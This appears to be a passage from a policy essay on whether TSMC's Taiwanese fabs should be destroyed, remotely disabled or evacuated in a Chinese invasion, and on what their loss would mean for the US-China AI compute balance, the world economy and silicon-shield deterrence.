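David Sacks, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the same argument as Chen. His main objection in the Council's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* is that Washington could make the fabs useless to China without force, by barring American companies from supporting them. He also doubts that the fate of the fabs would affect Beijing's decision to attack.

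Sacks also objects that talk of demolition helps Chinese propaganda. In early 2023 Chinese state media ran stories about an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the phrase. Sacks fears such stories persuade people in Taiwan that the United States sees them as pawns, which would make them less willing to resist.

McKinney replies that this was a disinformation campaign. He says the stories almost always left out that the destruction would follow a Chinese invasion, and that the 2021 article never proposed that the United States should act alone. He is right about the article. But O'Brien spoke of what the United States and its allies would allow, and Colby said the decision was not Taiwan's, so Beijing could base much of its story on what Americans had said. Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025) reported that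 in January 2025 a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office cited Colby's remarks as proof that Americans would destroy TSMC if they couldn't have it. The evidence supports Sacks on this point.

McKinney disagrees that demolition is unnecessary, arguing that relying on suppliers to cut off the fabs leaves China some hope of eventually running them and comes close to inviting Beijing to take them. Destroying the fabs would remove that hope. Collins and Erickson had objected that destruction would lock in the worst outcome, but McKinney says that is its purpose.

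He criticizes Flournoy more harshly. He says an invasion would itself do enormous economic damage, so her $2 trillion figure is an odd reason to spare the fabs unless she expects the United States to keep buying chips from occupied Taiwan. This is a good answer if China wins and keeps the island, but he overlooks the possibility that the invasion fails. Intact fabs would then be worth a great deal to Taiwan and its customers.

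According to Cliff's summary, Chan objects that the threat adds too little, because the loss of the chip industry would be small compared with the other economic damage to China from a war. Cliff agrees, but still sees some value in anything that would make an invasion more damaging for China, as long as the United States does not rely on punishment alone.

Chan would rather use TSMC to counter pressure short of war, such as incursions by Chinese aircraft and fishing fleets. In the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, he proposes that Taiwan respond by quietly delaying the company's investments in China or its chip exports there, which he calls a "silicon dagger". This threat is more believable because Taiwan could carry it out gradually and stop at any time, but it would not keep the fabs from an invader.

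### Evacuating the engineers

If the fabs were demolished, China could still use the engineers' knowledge on the mainland. Evacuating the engineers is meant to deny China that knowledge, and it would also leave the buildings and machines standing for them to come back to.

Evacuating the engineers would be hard to time. Once a blockade or an air campaign begins, few planes or ships will leave Taiwan. If the engineers go earlier, the fabs lose their staff while the island is still at peace, and their departure could start a panic. Many would refuse to go without their families. McKinney and Harris call for contingency plans but do not say how many people would need to leave or by what route. Sims, in *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants*, says that evacuation could cost the world economy more than $1 trillion but does not explain the figure.

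### The remote shut-off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable their most advanced machines if China invaded. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* opens by saying that the companies "have ways to disable" the machines. A rewritten version, the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, makes the stronger claim that plans are in place.

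The story rests on anonymous sources. Two people said US officials had privately raised concerns about what would happen to the fabs in an attack. Two others said ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of a possible invasion. The shut-off applies to EUV machines, which need regular servicing and updates. ASML could use its access for this work to force the machines to stop. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

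TNW (2024) also asked ASML for comment and got none. The article cited a statement on ASML's website that the company's software "steers and controls" its lithography machines. This is very weak evidence of a kill switch, because every modern chipmaking machine runs on software.

Bloomberg's report does not say who would order the shut-off, whether the Dutch government could compel ASML to act, or whether engineers in Taiwan could restart a machine afterwards. It also does not mention any test of the shut-off on a working production line. McKinney writes that the Dutch government has practised using the switch, but Bloomberg mentioned only the invasion simulations.

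In a 2026 dispute over export controls, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, and ASML denied it, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The dispute also touched on how closely ASML can control its machines, because Lutnick's suspicion makes sense only if he thought an EUV machine could run without ASML's cooperation.

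Even a shut-off that worked perfectly would not affect the older DUV lines.

### Disabling compared with destroying

If the invasion failed, ASML could restore a disabled machine's software, and TSMC could inspect the machine and tune the line again. A destroyed machine would need a replacement from ASML. In 2024 each one cost more than €200 million, and ASML had shipped just over 200 in about eight years. If TSMC had to replace 100, it would pay more than €20 billion and need about half as many machines as ASML had delivered to all its customers in that time. ASML's output has since grown, but rebuilding would still take years.

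This makes disabling the fabs a more credible threat than destroying them. Taiwan could carry it out without ruining itself, and a false alarm would interrupt production rather than destroy the industry. McKinney has come to see this "soft kill" as in some ways cleaner than demolition. It could stop all the machines almost simultaneously, and he thinks the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government adds credibility. However, a government outside the war might then make the decision, and China could also pressure that government.

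The disadvantage is that China would capture whole machines to study, and could try to get around the shut-off with help from captured staff.

McKinney also warns that China could block ASML's signal. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese vessels have already cut the two that serve Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the mainland coast. If China cut the main cables before an invasion and also used cyberattacks and jamming, ASML might be unable to send the signal. McKinney proposes satellite internet as a solution. In 2024 he judged Taiwan's arrangement with the satellite operator OneWeb inadequate because OneWeb's satellites do not relay signals to one another and are easier to jam than those of SpaceX's Starlink.

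Whether cutting the cables would prevent a shut-off depends on how the shut-off is designed, which is not public. Cutting them would block a command that had to come from the Netherlands, but not one that TSMC's staff could give inside the fab, provided they were willing and still controlled the building. A machine could also be built to stop if it lost contact with its maker for too long. Cutting the cables would then trigger the shut-off, but so might peacetime cable damage from an earthquake or a ship's anchor.

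## What capture or loss would mean for AI, the economy and deterrence

The AI processors already in data centres would keep working whether China captured the fabs or somebody disabled them. A war would mainly cut the supply of new ones. The country with the most chips installed would stay ahead at first, and a rival could catch up only by adding chips faster.

### Installed chips and new supply

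Let U and C be the American and Chinese stocks of AI compute, and u and c the amounts the two countries add each year. After t years, the American stock divided by the Chinese stock is

(U + ut) / (C + ct)

According to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has about 15%, though the paper notes that the Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. If the world's present stock is 100, the US stock (U) is 74, China's (C) is 15, and the ratio of U to C is 4.9. There seem to be no published estimates of u and c, the amounts each country would add after the loss of Taiwan's exports, so the values below are only illustrative.

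| After the loss of Taiwan's exports | u | c | Ratio after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries add the same amount | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| China adds less, for lack of imported chips and supplies | 5 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Fabs outside Taiwan double American additions | 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| China restarts some captured 7-nanometre lines | 5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Captured fabs triple China's additions | 5 | 15 | 1.5 |

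Even in the last row, the United States still has 50% more compute than China after three years, and China catches up only after about six. To catch up in three, China would have to add almost 25 a year, five times as much as the United States.

The last row is also unlikely under an embargo, which would probably stop 3- and 2-nanometre production for at least the first few years. It fits better with the takeover that Collins and Erickson imagine, in which the suppliers continue trading. But American companies might then also keep buying from TSMC, in which case u would be much higher than 5.

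The United States could lose far more from the interruption than China would gain from the fabs. In 2025 China produced the equivalent of about 160,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, compared with about 4 million from the United States, according to an essay in the online magazine Domino Theory. TSMC makes nearly all of the American chips in Taiwan. If the world's present stock of compute is set at 100, and the United States added another 100 a year in peacetime, China's own factories would add 4 a year at the same 25-to-1 ratio. After three years the United States would have about 14 times as much compute as China, compared with three times as much in the first row of the table.

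The calculation assumes that chips never fail or become obsolete. If a tenth of them did each year, the United States would at first lose 7.4 a year and add only 5, so its stock would shrink. China would lose less because its stock is smaller. The calculation also leaves out electricity, better software, attacks on data centres, and the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. It also assumes that captured fabs would start producing at once. If they needed a year to restart, the ratio in the last row would be 1.8 instead of 1.5.

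### Whose AI would suffer more

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that an invasion would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI. They expect a country's power to depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, and they recommend making them at home to avoid the risk in Taiwan. The production figures support their argument, because a country that gets most of its chips from Taiwan has more to lose than one that already has to manage with few.

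But China uses Taiwanese-made chips too. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that in a war Washington would almost certainly stop selling AI chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel could make. China's fabs would probably keep running unless somebody bombed them, but they are not yet competitive. The essay therefore suggests that the United States might keep much of its lead, though its author is unsure and thinks this depends on which country expands production faster.

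The two views are compatible if they measure different things. The United States could lose more of its expected growth than China and still have more compute at the end of the war, as it does in every row of the table.

It is also uncertain how long the shortage would last, and estimates vary too widely to be much use for planning. The LessWrong essay cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

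The essay also suggests that China could use the fabs as leverage without running them. It could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, then offer to back down if Washington loosened export controls or gave it access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. An American president who did not think advanced AI was very important might consider that a small concession to end a crisis. The settlement would then give China the help from suppliers that it could not get by force.

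Some evidence of how people reason through such a crisis comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies racing to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of the three lead facilitators from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. They reported that Taiwan often came up and players sometimes used force over it, but it did not decide who won. In the games, disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable. In roughly the most recent third of the games, compute drove China's actions toward Taiwan.

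That last result is better evidence about the players than about Beijing. The facilitators noticed that participants knew more about AI in later years, and people who know how much AI depends on chips will naturally think of Taiwan.

### The cost to the world economy

The best-known estimates come from Bloomberg Economics, which in 2024 put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion (The Day, *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*). A February 2026 report, which Insurance Journal (2026) republished, raised the estimate to $10.6 trillion in the first year. Newer figures appeared that June in Leonard's *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (2026).

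| Bloomberg Economics scenario | World GDP | Chinese GDP | US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China war, February 2026 | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% |
| US-China war, June 2026 | down more than 8% | down about 7% | down about 7% |
| Year-long blockade, February 2026 | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% |

China's projected loss in a war fell from 11% to about 7% between two estimates published four months apart, so these numbers are a rough guide at best. In both estimates, the world loses more than it did in the 2009 financial crisis or the pandemic.

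The February war scenario assumes that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific region, does not go nuclear and has effects lasting a year. All trade between the United States and China stops, and American allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods. The world loses 62% of its capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. (The Stimson Center's 90% probably refers to a narrower class of chips.) China also stops exporting chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories cut output in line with their chip supply, because one missing chip can keep a car from being finished. Outside China, output of advanced electronics falls by 75% and output in other chip-using industries by 65%. In China the shortfall is 30%.

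In the blockade scenario, most of the damage comes from the chip shortage. The damage in the war scenario can't be separated by cause as cleanly, because an industry may suffer from both missing chips and lost exports, and Bloomberg Economics counts only the larger of the two. Even if the fabs survived and kept exporting, many of those industries would still lose their foreign customers, so losing TSMC would not account for the whole $10.6 trillion.

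The model's estimate could be too high or too low. Stockpiles would soften the shortage, but if every industry that uses chips stopped completely, world GDP would fall by more than 15%. The model also leaves out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals, and it may underestimate how far share prices would fall now that so much of the American market depends on optimism about AI.

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that full sanctions on China by the Group of Seven rich democracies would cost the world economy $3 trillion, Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post. This is much lower than Bloomberg's estimate for a whole war, but it covers only the cost of the sanctions, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

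Governments would also have to decide who got the remaining chips. Leonard describes a private exercise in which European officials imagined that Taiwan's chip exports had halved. They were confident their economies would cope until the delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the chips, because Taiwan depended on American military support.

### RAND's exercise

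*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar exercise in the United States, which tested what Washington could do without going to war. The research organisation RAND divided people from the executive branch, Congress and chip-using industries into three teams. RAND's staff scripted the moves of China, Taiwan and the rest of the world, and ruled out an American military response.

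Both scenarios in the game began with China inspecting all ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan and forbidding Taiwan to sell high-end chips to the United States. In one, Taiwan agreed to unify after a year, and China took over working fabs that made more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The government teams wanted to restrict dealings with the fabs immediately. The industry team wanted to keep buying and saw hasty action by Washington as the bigger danger. The industry team's response supports Collins and Erickson's view that many customers would resist cutting off a Chinese-controlled TSMC, although this was only one team in one game.

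In the other scenario, Taiwan refused to unify and stopped exporting high-end chips to anyone. China then cut Taiwan's fuel imports until chip production stopped. The industry team now wanted the government to ration the remaining chips. Players suggested stockpiling, which would do little for high-end chips because companies design each one for a particular product. Martin and colleagues estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's capacity, and considered even that optimistic.

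They concluded that Washington could give in to Beijing, accept years of economic decline or go to war. The exercise excluded war, so the other choices were bound to look bleak. It also could not show whether the prospect of economic ruin would have deterred Beijing, because nobody played China. It did show how little the participants knew about the supply chain. Many were surprised by how much the United States depended on Taiwan, and the government players' first reaction was to ask for more analysis.

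Martin and colleagues concluded more broadly that the side better able to withstand a loss of Taiwanese chips has the advantage. If China can endure the loss longer, TSMC's importance gives Beijing a way to keep the United States and its allies out of a conflict.

### Does the silicon shield protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison wrote about the silicon shield in 2000. As Domino Theory summarises the idea, the United States, Japan and Europe would not allow China to stop Taiwan's exports of computer hardware. That protection came from other countries' need for the hardware, whereas Mark Liu's argument in 2022 relied more on China's own need for chips. Since then, the AI boom has made the United States more dependent on TSMC, while export controls have cut China off from TSMC's best products.

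Michael Turton, a columnist for the Taipei Times, argues in The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant* that Beijing claimed Taiwan long before TSMC mattered and would still claim it if the company disappeared tomorrow. He cites Hong Kong as evidence that the Communist Party puts political control ahead of economic gain.

Turton is convincing about why Beijing wants Taiwan, but a government can want territory for political reasons and still delay taking it because it expects heavy losses. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949 without invading. American and Taiwanese military strength may explain that restraint better than chips do.

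Taiwan's leaders have started to play down the "silicon shield". President Lai Ching-te said in February 2026 that American support for Taiwan predates its chip industry. Chen Ming-chi, the deputy foreign minister, said he was "not a true believer in the silicon shield" and that geography, values and democracy had made Taiwan important before semiconductors did. They have a reason to do so while TSMC expands in Arizona. Domino Theory reports that most people in Taiwan think the move abroad weakens the shield.

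Taiwan's chip industry could make an attack more likely. Pham and Scholten accept that if TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, China would have a reason to seize it, as Japan seized oil fields in the Second World War. McKinney's case for destroying the fabs rests on a similar worry. The Domino Theory essay agrees with Liu that China could not run captured fabs, but argues that the longer China lacks compute, the more reason it has to exploit Taiwan's position before the American lead in AI becomes too large to overcome. The motive is plausible, but the essay offers no direct evidence that Chinese leaders think this way.

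China might also gain from destroying Taiwan's chip industry. Claus Aasholm, a chip industry analyst, asks in *What if China doesn't want TSMC's factories* (2024) whether mined factories and kill switches would deter a government that planned to destroy the industry anyway. He says there is no sign that China is about to do this, and claims no expertise in geopolitics. Turton also thinks Beijing might wreck the fabs, either to demoralise the population or because they symbolise Taiwan's independence. While the fabs still work, he says, China can threaten to destroy them unless Taiwan surrenders.

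Aasholm's idea makes some sense if AI is the only consideration. If the fabs disappeared, the United States would lose most of its new chips, and its lead over China would stop growing. But in both of Bloomberg's war estimates, China loses at least as large a share of its GDP as the United States does, so Beijing would have to value its relative position in AI very highly to choose that outcome. China would more plausibly accept losing the fabs in a war it was fighting for other reasons. In that case, a threat by Taiwan or the United States to destroy them would deter very little.

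### Do export controls and overseas fabs weaken deterrence?

Pham and Scholten think that the shield depends on the whole supply chain behind TSMC. They call this the "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. Their argument rests on a finding from their own recent study that trade still deters military conflict, and that what countries trade now matters more than how much. Trade in a good deters conflict most when one company or country controls the good and the buyer has no substitute. Their article doesn't describe the study's data or method, so readers can't judge how closely its cases resemble Taiwan.

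Pham and Scholten therefore argue that American policy is undermining deterrence. Export controls force China to replace foreign machines and chips in peacetime, so it would lose less by going to war, as McKinney also concedes. Pham and Scholten also expect Americans to be less willing to defend Taiwan if production moves to the United States and they can get their chips at home.

Export controls reduce what China would lose if TSMC stopped production, which weakens deterrence, but they also make TSMC's fabs harder to run after a capture, which makes them less attractive to seize. If China had been free to buy EUV machines and had run hundreds of them for years, it would have trained staff, spare parts and local suppliers ready for a captured fab.

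Export controls have also kept China short of compute. Domino Theory cites an estimate that Huawei will not match Nvidia's H200, a chip Washington now allows China to buy, until late 2027 at the earliest. It also cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who argues that the controls have made China develop its own chipmaking equipment faster than expected. Pham and Scholten accept that controls delay China, but say Washington is wasting the time gained by changing its mind. Washington lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025, and by mid-2026 it had cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies. Pham and Scholten would prefer narrower controls, with clear conditions for lifting them.

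Overseas fabs have a more obvious benefit, which is that they reduce the damage if Taiwan's fabs stop production. In the compute table, doubling American additions raises the ratio after three years from 3.0 to 3.5. Bloomberg's figures for German carmakers show a larger effect. Losing Taiwanese chips would put up to 1.9 million BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen vehicles at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, as advanced chip production grows in the United States and Europe. Pham and Scholten support TSMC's fabs in Arizona, but object to trying to move the entire supply chain to America.

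Nobody knows how these fabs will affect America's willingness to defend Taiwan. RAND expects the United States and its allies to be readier to help the less they have to fear from a chip shortage, which is the opposite of what Pham and Scholten expect. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), Lyle Goldstein also thinks the investment could draw the United States into a war, but he regards this as a danger. He argues that TSMC's Arizona plants may come to look like a bribe for American protection, and that guarding chip factories in Taiwan is no reason to fight a nuclear power.

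Much depends on when a war might come. Pham and Scholten admit that their case assumes the risk is spread fairly evenly over the coming years, and that someone who expected war soon might reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead. Jennifer Welch of Bloomberg Economics told Leonard that deterrence "may be at its weakest point in years", though Leonard saw no sign that Xi planned to invade soon. Before 2030, China is unlikely to have a working Chinese-made EUV machine, and most of TSMC's leading-edge capacity will still be in Taiwan, so China and the United States would both still depend heavily on the existing supply chain. The loss of deterrence that worries Pham and Scholten would matter more in the 2030s, if China's machines work and the American fabs are finished.
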